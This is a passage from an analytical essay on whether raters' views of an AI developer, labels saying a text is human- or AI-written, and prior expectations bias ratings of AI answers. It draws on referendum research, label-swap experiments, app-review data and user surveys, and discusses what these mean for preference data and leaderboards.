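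But the question had also changed. The 2016 package revised about a third of the constitution's articles, and voters had to accept or reject the package as a whole. Someone who wanted fewer senators but opposed a stronger central state had good reason to vote No, whatever they thought of Renzi. The 2020 vote was only about cutting the size of parliament, and the major parties either supported the cut or did not campaign against it.

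Bergman and Passarelli (2021), in *Protest against the politicians*, compared possible reasons for switching from No to Yes. The strongest predictor was a person's opinion of the reform, followed by approval of the government. Opinions of the economy had worsened during the pandemic, which should have reduced the Yes vote if Leininger's correlation were simply causal. The 2020 survey measured opinion of the reform by asking whether people agreed with cutting the number of politicians, which was nearly the question on the ballot, so the strength of that predictor is less surprising. Bergman and Passarelli interpret many of these Yes votes as a protest against politicians in general. Voters could express that protest by answering the question on the ballot, so a Yes vote could be both a judgment of the reform and a protest.

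### Ireland's two votes on the same treaty

Ireland provides a clearer comparison. Its voters rejected the Nice Treaty, which prepared the European Union to admit new members, in 2001 and approved it in 2002. According to Trinity College Dublin's *Research on EU referendums*, satisfaction with the government fell sharply between the two votes, so the treaty should have done worse the second time if voters had mainly been judging the government.

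Garry, Marsh and Sinnott (2005), in *‘Second-order’ versus ‘Issue-voting’ Effects in EU Referendums*, tested whether people's views on Europe or their views of the government and parties better predicted how they voted. In their regressions, views on Europe predicted votes better in both referendums, especially the second. Opinions on admitting new members became a much stronger predictor between 2001 and 2002, which was the largest change.

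Trinity College Dublin reports that voters also felt better informed the second time. Their votes became easier to predict. Pseudo-R², which compares a model's fit with that of a model without predictors, rose by between 8 and 15 points. Voters showed little sign of having warmed to the European Union, so they may have given their existing views on it more weight. In the formula from the first section, the attitude m became more hostile, but the quality term q apparently counted for more. An unpopular source does not necessarily produce a large source effect if people have a clear view of what they are judging.

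Voters were better informed the second time, but other things had changed too. For *The Puzzle of Double Referendums in the European Union*, Atikcan (2015) interviewed 38 campaigners about repeat votes in Ireland and Denmark. In each case, the treaty's supporters first obtained reassurances on the points that had worried voters, such as Ireland's military neutrality in the case of Nice, and then stressed the risks of a second rejection. They also campaigned much harder. Ireland's Labour Party, then in opposition, asked people not to use the vote against the government, with the slogan "Hold your Fire. The Government Can Wait. Europe Can't. Vote Yes". Atikcan cites earlier research suggesting that the stronger Nice campaign brought more Yes voters to the polls, so the two electorates were not quite the same.

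Ireland repeated the pattern with the Lisbon Treaty, which voters rejected in 2008 and approved in 2009. Atikcan notes that, for both Lisbon and Nice, the Irish government was much less popular when the treaty passed than when it failed. This is strong evidence against the idea that government popularity alone decides European referendums, though it does not rule out a smaller influence on some voters. Elkink, Quinlan and Sinnott, who studied the second Lisbon vote, warn that Irish referendums on Europe differ so much that findings from them may not apply elsewhere.

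The Irish surveys share a weakness with the Italian ones. As De Angelis and colleagues acknowledge, people often learn what to think about a policy from politicians they trust, so their opinion on the issue can reflect their opinion of the government. If this happened in Ireland, Garry and colleagues' method would count some of the government's influence as the issue's.

The Italian and Irish results are compatible. De Angelis and colleagues expect people to rely on their opinion of the government most when the question is complex and leaders encourage it. Italy's 2016 referendum met both conditions, because the package was complicated and Renzi told voters that his job depended on it. Irish voters in 2002 felt better informed about the treaty than they had the year before, and Labour, an opposition party, told them to save any protest against the government for another time.

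### What this suggests about ratings

We can compare the rater to a voter, the answer to a proposal and the developer to the government. None of these studies involved AI, so we can use the analogy to make predictions but not as evidence that they are true.

The first prediction is that source effects will be stronger when raters think little depends on their verdict on the answer. A user who presses thumbs-down sees no consequence for the model, and so loses nothing by using the button to express annoyance with the company. The Italian case complicates this prediction because the 2016 referendum was important in itself, but Renzi raised the stakes of the other question, the one about himself. A boycott or a public scandal could similarly make a low rating feel like a way to hurt an AI company. The wave of one-star ChatGPT reviews in 2026 may be an example.

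Source effects should also be stronger when raters know little about what they are judging. A company's reputation should matter more for a medical answer that the rater cannot check than for a sum that she can. This prediction has the most support of those here, from the difference between well-informed and poorly informed Italians and from the two Nice votes, although nobody assigned people at random to be well informed in either country. The form of the question may also matter. A rater who must give a long answer a single score is like a voter judging the Italian package of 2016. If she likes some parts and dislikes others, she has no obvious way to combine them, and her opinion of the company can decide the score. That opinion should have less influence when she is asked whether one particular claim is correct.

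Finally, source effects should be stronger when raters have no other way to express their opinion of the developer. The evidence from elections is limited and consists mainly of Reif and Schmitt's explanation for spoiled ballots in three countries. Gal and Rucker tested the idea more directly in experiments.

The Italian experiment suggests that if a company's reputation collapses, ratings of its unchanged answers should fall when raters can see its name, just as Renzi's name came to hurt his reform. A developer comparing this month's ratings with last year's could mistake the change in reputation for a change in the model.

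### Where the analogy fails

Developers pay many raters, and may check their work or stop hiring them if their ratings look careless, whereas nobody checks whether a voter has read the constitution. Unlike voters, paid annotators have a financial reason to follow the instructions and more to lose by using their ratings to protest. But annotators paid by the task earn more by working quickly, which encourages mental shortcuts. The prediction about low stakes therefore fits ordinary users better than paid annotators, who may care about a rating because their income depends on it.

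Many raters also don't know whose answer they are judging. Italians could hardly avoid knowing that the reform was Renzi's, but an annotator comparing two unlabelled answers may not know which company produced either. She can't reward or punish the source unless she can at least guess what it is. Even if she knows the company, she can't vote against it when both answers are its own.

Each person votes once in a referendum, and the next may be years away, whereas an annotator may judge hundreds of answers in a week. This repetition could weaken a source effect, because practice and comparison make it easier to tell good answers from bad ones, and keeping up a protest becomes tiresome. But a rater with a fixed low opinion of a company can apply it to every answer, so one person's attitude may enter the data hundreds of times.

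Paid annotators rate whatever the developer gives them, so they have no equivalent of low turnout. Users who can give a thumbs up or down, like voters, choose whether to take part, and the angriest may be the most willing. A fall in a product's ratings could therefore mean that the same users have become harsher or that contented users have stopped rating.

Votes and ratings also affect outcomes differently. A protest by 5% of voters doesn't change the result if the proposal still passes. A reward model has no passing threshold because developers fit it to all the ratings. Even a minority's protest can therefore shift the scores it learns.

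## Does knowing who made an answer change its rating?

Evidence from elections can only suggest how raters might behave, but label-swap experiments can test it directly. Most of these experiments with AI text have labeled it as written by either a person or a machine, and very few have used company names.

### The same text under a human or an AI label

In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2025) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to choose between a text by a person and a text by an AI model. Each pair was a Wikipedia introduction and an AI rewording of it, two summaries of a news story, or two persuasive passages on the same topic. Some workers saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw swapped labels, so that the AI's text appeared as "Human Generated". The workers made 16,200 judgements in total.

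Workers who saw no labels chose the AI's text slightly more often than the person's. When asked which text a person had written, they were wrong about half the time for rewordings and persuasive passages, and 43% of the time for summaries. Workers who saw labels mostly chose the text labeled as human, whoever had written it.

Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, found a smaller effect with literary writing. They had GPT-4 write its own versions of 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that tells the same story about a bus passenger in 99 ways. Each of 556 participants read five pairs of passages and chose the one in each pair that better matched the required style, such as a sonnet or a story in Cockney dialect. Participants chose GPT-4's passages 13.7 percentage points more often when the human and AI labels were swapped than when they were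 correct.

The table shows how often the AI's text won in each experiment. The last row is from Haverals and Martin, and the others are from Zhu and colleagues.

| Task | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Wins for the human label if the texts were equally good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% | 67% |
| Summary | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% | 69% |
| Persuasion | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% | 66% |
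| Literary style | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 57% |

The last column comes from the Bradley–Terry formula with a source term. Suppose that a human label adds a fixed amount, L, to a text's lead. Correct labels then take L away from the AI text's lead and swapped labels add L to it, so L is half the distance between the two results, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of winning). For rewordings,

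L = ½ [ln(0.684/0.316) − ln(0.352/0.648)] ≈ 0.69

and a lead of 0.69 wins about 67% of the time. The same calculation predicts how often the AI's text should win when nobody sees a label. It gives 52% for rewordings and 55% for literary passages, close to the actual results, although for summaries it gives 59% against an actual 55%. In most of these tasks, then, the human label worked much like a fixed bonus.

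Parshakov, Naidenova and colleagues (2025), in *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content*, found a much smaller bonus. Their 846 participants saw popular questions from Quora and Stack Overflow, each with one answer by a person and one by ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Llama. Half of the participants, chosen at random, knew which was which. Knowing this raised the log-odds of choosing the human answer by 0.109, enough to turn an even split into about 53%. People who knew still preferred the AI's answers, although the paper's full title ends with "Until They Know It's AI". The estimate is also less certain than it looks, because Parshakov and colleagues calculated its margin of error by grouping participants by gender, a method that is reliable only with many groups.

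The experiments differ in too many ways to establish why the bonus varied so much. People may have relied on the label when they had little else to judge by. Zhu and colleagues asked the AI models to match the length of the human texts, and workers could barely tell the AI and human texts apart. Parshakov and colleagues' AI answers were on average at least a fifth longer than the human ones, which gave people a more obvious difference to judge. This explanation would fit the referendum evidence, in which poorly informed voters relied most on their opinion of the government.

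The labels in Haverals and Martin's label-swap experiment named Queneau, a celebrated author, so some people may have been deferring to a famous writer rather than to humans in general. A follow-up with the neutral labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" gave similar results, but its judges were language models, which had shown a stronger bias than people in the main experiment.

Zhu and colleagues asked the workers who saw no labels to guess which text was human-written before choosing one. This is a flaw in the experiment, because it made those workers think about the source too. Their guesses were related to their choices, but they may have chosen a text because of who they thought wrote it, or guessed the source from how much they liked the text.

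### Does the label help people or hurt AI?

When people choose between two texts labeled as human and AI, the labels could lead them to think better of the human work or worse of the AI work, and the votes would be the same either way. The distinction matters to developers because chatbot users usually rate an AI answer with no human answer beside it, so a penalty for AI would affect their ratings while a bonus for human authors would not.

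Walsh's *Study gauges how people perceive AI-created content* describes an experiment in which Zhang and Gosline had people rate the quality of advertisements for retail products and messages for uncontroversial campaigns, such as one against junk food. Professional writers produced some of the pieces, GPT-4 produced others, and the rest were joint work in which either the person or GPT-4 wrote the final version. One group of raters wasn't told how the pieces were made, another knew about the four methods but not which piece came from which, and a third knew the method behind each piece. Raters with no information preferred the AI's work. Knowing the method raised people's opinion of work that humans had contributed to, but didn't change their opinion of the AI's work. Zhang and Gosline call this human favouritism rather than aversion to AI.

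Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, found a similar pattern in judgements of reasoning. They asked 505 people in the United States to rate, from 1 to 5, the logic of comments on news articles. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as the argument that Nepalese people should keep fearing snakes because the tradition has saved lives. People had written all the comments with AI assistance, but the researchers told different groups different things about who had written them.

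| What participants learned about the author | Average rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| Nothing | 2.40 |

The human label raised the rating of a bad argument by nearly a full point compared with no label, while the AI label did not lower it. Sound comments received similar ratings whatever the label, averaging about 3.84. That average was well below the top of the scale, so the scale's upper limit cannot explain why the human label didn't raise these ratings. Similarly, in Landy and Sigall's essay experiment, the supposed author's looks mattered most when the essay was poor.

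The gap between sound and fallacious comments was about 1.4 points without a label, but only about half a point under the human label. Subtracting a constant from every human-labelled comment would correct the average but not restore that gap. A source effect can therefore make ratings less informative about the text, as well as too high or too low.

There is also evidence of a penalty for AI. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment in which half of a random sample of British adults read a text labelled as AI-generated and the other half read it without a label. The label lowered perceived accuracy but had few wider effects. However, readers of an unlabelled text may assume that a person wrote it and rate it higher for that reason. If so, the label removed a bonus for human writing rather than adding a penalty for AI. Nahar and colleagues'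 participants did not seem to make this assumption, since they rated unlabelled comments much as they rated comments attributed to AI.

Many other experiments compare an AI label only with a human one, so they can't show whether raters penalize AI or favor people. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, for instance, describes research in which thousands of readers gave lower ratings to writing they thought a machine had produced. The difference hardly changed between poetry and prose, or between human characters and aliens, so the result is unlikely to depend on one unusual text.

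The label can change how people read a text as well as how they score it. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) surveyed 142 people about their trust in health information, then repeated the test in a laboratory with 40 people while tracking their eyes and measuring their heart activity and skin temperature. People trusted a text more when its label named a human professional, although they trusted text actually written by a language model more than text written by professionals. Their eye movements and pupil size also varied with the label.

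Nahar and colleagues' participants spent an average of about 25 minutes on the task when they believed a human had written the comments, alone or with AI assistance, and 28 minutes otherwise. Chaiken and Ledgerwood's theory would predict this, since someone who trusts the author reaches the confidence they want sooner. The difference in time may also explain why bad arguments gained the most from the human label, because careful reading exposes fallacies.

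### Attitudes to a particular developer

People who use ChatGPT or any rival chatbot know that an AI wrote the answer. Their attitude to AI in general might lower the ratings of all these products, but it would not favour one company over another. To find out whether a company's reputation affects its ratings, researchers need to change what people believe about that company.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, came close to doing this. They recruited 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most economists about an issue such as rent control, and had each discuss it with ChatGPT. Some people first saw a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party they opposed. A stronger version also described the possible political leanings of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, and showed him with a politician from that party (Nancy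 Pelosi for Republicans, Donald Trump for Democrats).

Without a warning, the conversation reduced people's agreement with the mistaken view by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the stronger warning, it reduced agreement by 0.86 points, or 28% less. People who saw this warning also rated ChatGPT as less persuasive, by 0.31 standard deviations. These lower ratings may have been accurate, because ChatGPT had persuaded these people less. They are therefore not clear evidence of a source effect, even though every group talked to the same model.

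The warning also changed the conversations. People who saw the stronger version wrote and argued more, so the groups were not rating identical text. DiGiuseppe and Robison interpret the extra arguing as people defending their party. Nahar and colleagues' participants, by contrast, spent less time on supposedly human-written comments and let more fallacies pass. People seem to scrutinize text less when they trust its source and more when they are suspicious of it.

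Mentioning Altman's politics may have added little to the effect. The milder warning, which did not mention him, reduced persuasion by 23%, and the difference between 23% and 28% is well within the margin of error. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from the claim about training data. Unlike a photograph of Altman with a politician, that claim is a reason to doubt what ChatGPT says about economics, so much of the effect could be reasonable inference rather than dislike of OpenAI.

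Liu and colleagues had participants debate the same model under an American or a Chinese company's name, and also asked them how objective the chatbot had been. This question is closer to a rating of the answers than their measure of persuasion is. The company's nationality made no significant difference. The data were about nine times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one, though the researchers could not completely rule out a small effect. Human-like trust in the supposedly Chinese model was 0.26 standard deviations lower at the start, but this did not carry over to people's judgement of the conversation.

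The results may differ because DiGiuseppe and Robison gave people a specific reason to expect biased answers on political and economic matters, while Liu and colleagues gave only a nationality, in a description that otherwise praised the model as a leader in its field. Another possible reason is that people already had opinions about ChatGPT and American politics but had never heard of the invented companies.

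Grok already has a reputation that divides people by party, which is probably why its name mattered in the fact-checking experiment described earlier. The same researchers analysed about 1.67 million fact-check requests that X users made to Grok and Perplexity in 2025. According to *@Grok Is This True?*, people who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, so a difference in accuracy probably does not explain the political divide.

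This divide creates a problem for in-product ratings even if every user rates answers fairly. People choose a chatbot partly because of what they think of the company, and only its users can rate its answers. If Grok's users tend to like its owner, Elon Musk, comparing its thumbs-up rate with Perplexity's would mean comparing two different sets of people.

### ChatGPT's reviews after the Pentagon deal

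On 28 February 2026, after news of OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon, the ChatGPT app received nearly nine times as many one-star reviews as the day before (a 775% rise) and half as many five-star reviews, according to the app-tracking company Sensor Tower.

The deal created a natural experiment, one that no researcher set up. It gave many people a reason to dislike OpenAI but didn't affect how well ChatGPT answered their questions. A sudden drop in answer quality on the same day would be a remarkable coincidence, so the wave of reviews is good evidence that people give an AI product protest ratings when its developer angers them.

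The setting encouraged protest because app store reviews are public, and a low score can embarrass a company and discourage new customers. People may also have been waiting for an occasion to protest. DiGiuseppe and Robison mention a "QuitGPT" movement, which had begun earlier in the year among left-wing organisers angered by political donations from AI companies and their executives. However, some one-star reviews may have been sincere judgments of the app rather than protests. A person who came to fear that the military would see their conversations had a real reason to think less of it.

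The size of the wave is hard to judge from percentages alone. If an app normally receives few one-star reviews, a ninefold increase may still involve a tiny share of its users. Five-star reviews may have fallen partly because contented users chose not to praise OpenAI that day.

Sensor Tower's figures do not show that OpenAI's training data changed. An app store review scores the whole product, not a particular answer, so it cannot serve as preference data. The thumbs under ChatGPT's answers can affect training, as they did in April 2025, but the figures do not include them. Angry users might also have pressed thumbs-down more often, but they had less reason to, since other customers would never see it. Some of the angriest may have stopped using ChatGPT, which could have raised the average thumb rating because the users who remained minded the deal least.

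### Perceived political slant without names

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) collected 180,126 judgements from 10,007 Americans on whether AI answers to political questions leaned left or right. The raters did not know which company had made each answer. They saw Grok as one of the most left-leaning models, even though its owner, Elon Musk, is a prominent ally of Trump and has complained about "woke" AI. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, a post in which Hall describes the research, ranks Grok as the most left-wing model of all and reports that even Democrats saw a left-wing slant in almost all the models.

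Musk's reputation cannot easily explain this result, because the judgements were blind. Participants were responding to the text, or possibly to a guess about its source, and few would have guessed that a left-leaning answer came from Musk's company. If only Republicans had noticed a slant, it might have reflected their suspicion of AI companies in general, but Democrats noticed it too, and they had less reason to invent a bias in their own favour.

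No group of participants in the study saw the models' names, so the study cannot show whether people would have judged Grok differently if they had. Republicans might have forgiven a left-leaning answer from Musk's company, or it might have annoyed them more because they expected better. Finding a source effect would require comparing these ratings with ratings of the same answers by people who saw the names.

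The fact-checking experiment that disclosed Grok's name can't supply the named ratings, since it used different texts and did not measure ratings. Grok also changes over time. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, a later study, Grok was the exception to a pattern of greater approval among liberals. Approval is different from perceived slant, but Grok's answers may also have moved to the right between the two studies. If we compared blind ratings from one year with named ratings from another, we could mistake such a change for an effect of the name.

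### Identical answers under different company names

Nobody appears to have published a label-swap experiment in which people rate identical answers under the names of different real companies, and this is the main gap in the evidence. Liu and colleagues came closest to the right design, but their companies were fictitious and the conversations varied from person to person. DiGiuseppe and Robison used a real company but changed what people knew about it, not its name. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) swapped the names of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on the same texts, but the raters were the language models themselves.

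In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), 24 students who had taken a course on digital circuits compared answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, knowing which model had written each one. They picked the pairs to compare, often because they already knew or liked those models. The researchers chose this setup because students normally know which chatbot they are using, and they wanted brand recognition to have its usual effect. But no second group rated the same answers blind, so we can't tell how much of a student's preference came from the brand and how much from the explanation of the circuit.

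The human-or-AI experiments can't fill this gap, because people may generally believe that human writing is more authentic or careful, and no such belief distinguishes Claude from Gemini. Many raters may have no opinion of either company, which would make the average effect of a name small. The effect could still be large among people with strong opinions, as the response to the Pentagon deal suggests, and it could go in opposite directions for different groups, as it did with Grok.

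## Do expectations and past experience with AI change ratings?

Most people who open a chatbot have already heard how capable it is, and many have used it or a competitor. Researchers can vary what people have heard about a model while keeping the company the same. Morabito and colleagues did this with the names of real models in the experiment described in the first section.

### One model, several descriptions

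In that experiment, Morabito and colleagues had 162 people use a GPT or Claude model after reading an inflated, accurate or deflated description of it on a landing page. The page gave a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The experiment used three models from each company, ranging from weak to strong, so someone who read about GPT-5 might actually use GPT-3.5. The researchers used every pairing of described and actual model from the same company equally often, so 54 people read each kind of description.

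Participants used the model to recreate a picture, write a message applying for a sales job and invent funny acronyms. They rated the model before and after the session, and said after each task whether the model had fallen short of, met or exceeded their expectations. Before and after each task, they also rated how confident they were in doing it with the model. GPT-5 scored the quality of what they produced.

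The table shows the average ratings before use.

| Description | Usefulness and ease of use (1–5) | Intelligence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Inflated | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| Accurate | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Deflated | 3.96 | 4.79 |

Most of the gap in perceived intelligence came from the deflated descriptions. They lowered the rating by 0.54 points compared with accurate ones, while inflated descriptions raised it by only 0.13, which could easily be chance.

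The paper is inconsistent about when people gave these ratings, probably because of a mistake in the write-up. It describes the procedure as if people took the first survey before they saw the landing page. If so, the page could not have caused the gap, and chance alone would produce such a large gap in perceived intelligence only about once in a thousand experiments.

Opinions fell after inflated descriptions and rose after deflated ones, which narrowed but did not close the gap between the two groups. Morabito and colleagues report each group's average change but not its average final rating, so how much of the gap remained is unclear. In this design, only a weak or middling model can have an inflated description, so people who read inflated descriptions used weaker models on average than people who read deflated ones. If model quality affected ratings at all, this difference would have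 helped narrow the gap.

### What changed people's opinions?

Morabito and colleagues then looked for what best predicted the change in each person's ratings. The figures below are standardized, so 0.47 means that someone one standard deviation above average on the predictor was typically 0.47 standard deviations above average in rating change.

| Predictor | Change in usefulness and ease of use | Change in intelligence |
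|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Gain in confidence | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Expectations met | 0.47 | 0.50 |

All the figures except the two for quality are statistically significant. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the one Morabito and colleagues draw, which is that users' evaluations, including the preference data behind public leaderboards, measure how well someone managed expectations at least as much as they measure the model.

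One problem is that "expectations met" and a change in rating partly measure the same thing. Suppose someone expects a model to deserve 4 out of 7 and comes to think it deserves 6. Her rating rises by 2, and she will also say the model exceeded her expectations. Both measures compare her experience with the same starting point, so they would rise together even if her experience depended entirely on the quality of the work. Morabito and colleagues reply that the two measures use different scales, are taken at different times, and cover different things, one a single task and the other the model as a whole. These differences reduce the overlap but do not remove it.

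Confidence is a more independent predictor, but it overlaps with usefulness too. In the confidence survey, people reported whether they had succeeded at the task using the chatbot, and in the usefulness survey, whether the chatbot had improved their chances of success. The intelligence scale has no question about success, and its link with confidence is weaker. People may also have become confident because the model impressed them, rather than rating it highly because they were confident.

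The measure of quality was also imprecise. GPT-5's scores had an average correlation of only 0.30 with those of human raters, and 0.16 for the acronyms. The human raters agreed with one another no better overall, as one would expect for judgments of humor. A participant who loved her acronyms had good reason to think well of the model even if GPT-5 gave them a low score. The picture task could reveal little about the models, because the same image generator drew every picture. Still, GPT-5's scores rose with the strength of the model, so they did capture something about quality. With 162 people, the true correlation between quality and perceived intelligence could plausibly lie between about −0.05 and 0.26, so quality may have had a modest effect that the experiment was too small to detect.

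The researchers did not adjust their p-values for the number of tests they ran. The initial gap in perceived intelligence (p = 0.0009) would still be statistically significant after a strict adjustment for dozens of tests, but the gap in usefulness (p = 0.029) would not be significant after adjusting for even two tests.

The weakest part of the argument is applying this experiment to leaderboards. Participants gave a general opinion of one named model after a long session, and never chose between two answers. Arena's official votes are also blind, so a model's description can affect them only if voters recognise the model's style. The result applies more directly to in-product ratings and satisfaction surveys, where people know what they are using.

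### When praise helps and when it backfires

Expectations can push a rating in either direction. In assimilation, people see what they expected to see, so praise makes a model seem better. In a contrast effect, people notice how the model differs from what they expected, so the same praise makes it seem worse. If m in the formula from the first section is how good the rater expects the model to be, then β, the weight on m, is positive under assimilation and negative under contrast.

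People who read inflated descriptions of a model lowered their ratings after using it, but contrast would require their ratings to fall below those of people who had read a modest description of the same model. Morabito and colleagues report that the groups kept their original order, which suggests assimilation that weakened with use.

In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) found that people who had been led to expect a competent chatbot rated the same service lower than people who had expected less. Participants planned a holiday with a chatbot that the researchers compared to a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional. Customer-support workers secretly typed the replies, without knowing which comparison each participant had read. Before the conversation, people expected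 the chatbots described as competent to be more usable, at 3.10 on a five-point scale against 2.41 for the others. Afterwards, they rated the competent ones at 3.58 and the others at 4.02. Ratings rose in both groups, so the chatbots described as competent did not disappoint people outright.

The size of the mismatch may explain why the two experiments disagree. A "toddler" that can compare flights is startling, while a strong GPT model described as a weaker one may just seem a little better than expected. *An exploration of the relation between expectations and user experience* offers some support for this. In its two experiments, people read a review of a simple online game and then played it. Their ratings tended to match their expectations when the game's quality confirmed them, but not when it clashed with them. However, *People more likely to enjoy new phone if expectations favorable,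 study finds* (2010) describes research by Raita and Oulasvirta in which users forgave a phone's usability problems because they had expected it to be good.

The wording of the question may also matter. Khadpe and colleagues avoided asking whether the chatbot had met expectations, because the question draws attention to any gap. Morabito and colleagues asked it after every task. For the acronyms, the average answer on a scale from 1 (fell short) to 3 (exceeded) was 2.37 after a deflated description and 2.06 after an inflated one. This looks like a contrast effect, although the group given deflated descriptions also had stronger models on average. A company may therefore get better scores by advertising modestly if it asks "Did this meet your expectations?", but by boasting if it asks "How intelligent is this model?"

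### Beliefs about motives, and AI that does nothing

In an influential early experiment, *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) told participants either that a mental-health chatbot was caring, that it was manipulative or that it had no motives. According to Zewe, in *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 310 people took part. Of those told the chatbot was caring, 88% believed it, compared with 44% of those told it was manipulative. The group told it was caring also rated its advice higher.

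Half of the participants used a chatbot based on GPT-3, and half used a version of ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s. The descriptions had larger effects with GPT-3. One likely reason is that people who thought the chatbot cared wrote to it more warmly, and it replied more warmly. Some of the difference in ratings may therefore reflect a real difference between the conversations.

*The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) tested an AI placebo, a feature that does nothing except raise expectations. People solved word puzzles with a system that supposedly adapted to them. They made no fewer errors, but their belief that the system would help weakened only slightly after they used it.

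Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, also tried to lower expectations. They told some people that an AI would help them recognise letters flashed on a screen, and others that it would make them worse at the task. There was no AI, but both groups expected to do better with it and still thought well of it afterwards. In a second experiment, with 95 people, the negative description again did not lower expectations. With the landing pages, by contrast, the deflated descriptions had the larger effect. Those pages ranked a model against others from the same company, and such a ranking may be easier to accept than a claim that AI makes people worse at a task.

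High expectations don't always affect ratings after use. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), 28 students used the same ordinary computer mouse three times, and twice believed that AI was assisting it. That belief raised the performance they expected from 3.61 to about 5.6 on a seven-point scale. Their accuracy did not differ reliably, and neither did their ratings of usability and workload afterwards. In interviews, though, many described the supposedly assisted mouse as smoother or faster. A sample of 28 could miss a small effect. Users can also easily tell whether a mouse has hit its target, so expectations have less room to affect ratings than they do with an answer the user can't check.

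*Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (Klesel and Messer, 2026) did find a difference in an experiment with chatbots. Participants chose between a model with five stars for performance and a more energy-efficient one with three, but both were GPT-4o mini. Among the 173 people who saw the energy labels, those who picked the three-star model reported lower satisfaction (a median of 5.33 against 6.00) and lower quality (5.00 against 5.33). Assimilation, in which ratings move toward expectations, would produce this difference. However, participants chose their own label, and people who care more about energy use may also be harder to please with AI. Assigning the stars at random would have ruled out that explanation.

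### Earlier answers and earlier systems

Experience with one AI system can change the standard that people apply to the next. Chen and colleagues found that Arena voters had become harder to please. They explain this with adaptation-level theory, which holds that the same thing seems worse to people as they get used to better things. They also cite evidence that people react more strongly to quality below their expectations than to quality above them. A model that falls short of expectations may therefore lose more goodwill than a model that exceeds them by the same amount gains.

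A bad experience with one AI may affect how people judge others. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) used two experiments to test whether an immoral act by one AI lowers people's moral opinion of AIs in general, and its subtitle summarizes the result: "Humans Judge All AIs for the Actions of One". Moral opinions differ from ratings of answers, but if the effect extended to ratings, it would lower them for every company, including those whose systems had done nothing wrong.

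The same process could happen within an hour. An annotator who has just read five excellent answers may rate an adequate one as poor, but rate it as good after five bad ones. This mostly adds noise if each annotator sees the answers in a different random order. But if one model's answers are shown together, weak early answers could lower the ratings of later ones, creating a source effect. Language models used as judges may have a related weakness. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that showing them earlier scores makes their later scores less independent.

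*Trapped by Expectations* (2025) found only a weak link between people's satisfaction with a whole chat session and whether individual replies had met their expectations. The correlation with satisfaction was 0.16 for the first prompt, 0.15 for the last, and −0.14 for the share of prompts whose replies fell short. A correlation of 0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the variation in satisfaction.

In the landing-page experiment, by contrast, whether the model met expectations on the final task, the acronyms, predicted the overall change in ratings better than whether it met them on the picture or the job message. This may be because people remembered the last task best, or because the acronyms were the most open-ended task. The acronyms always came last, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The descriptions also affected behaviour most on the acronyms, and for the same reason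 it is unclear whether this was because of the task or because the descriptions' influence had grown during the session.

Neither study tested whether a bad answer lowers the rating of a later one. A researcher could test this by inserting an error into some conversations at random, then having all raters rate the same later reply. A lower rating would not prove that the rater was unfair, because it is reasonable to doubt a date from a chatbot that has just got another one wrong.

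### Why a product's own users are a biased sample

Past experience also affects who gives a rating. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed 388 people, recruited mainly through technology forums, about the chatbots they had used in the previous six months. The 100 people who had started with ChatGPT rated their satisfaction with it 4.16 out of five on average, compared with 2.82 among the 39 who had tried another chatbot first.

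Expectations could explain this gap, since people who started with a rival chatbot could compare ChatGPT with it. Awan and colleagues suggest that a person's first chatbot sets the standard for later ones. But the survey did not assign anyone a first chatbot. Someone who started with a rival and liked it may use ChatGPT only occasionally, for tasks the rival handles badly. Someone who started with ChatGPT and hated it may have stopped using it more than six months before the survey, and so would not have been asked to rate it.

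Frequency of use raises the same difficulty. Daily users of ChatGPT gave it 3.89 and less frequent users 3.28, but frequent use may raise ratings, or people who like it may use it more often. ChatGPT and DeepSeek, a Chinese rival, both averaged 3.78, but equal scores can come from users with different experience. More than half of ChatGPT's users had used it for over 18 months, so many unhappy users had had time to leave. More than half of DeepSeek's users had started within the past six months, and some may still have been enjoying the novelty. The survey also asked people to rate several chatbots in turn, and Awan and colleagues acknowledge that one rating could have influenced the next.

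Average ratings can mislead a developer when unhappy users leave. Suppose a chatbot has 100 users, of whom 50 would give it five stars and 50 would give it two, for an average of 3.5. If 30 of the unhappy users leave, the average rises to 4.14, although no answer has improved. If the developer had instead fixed the worst faults before anyone left, and the unhappy users had stayed and given it three stars, the average would have been 4.0. A developer who looked only at the average would prefer the version with the faults, even though it lost 30 users.

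## When does a model's persona distort a rating, and when is it part of what is rated?

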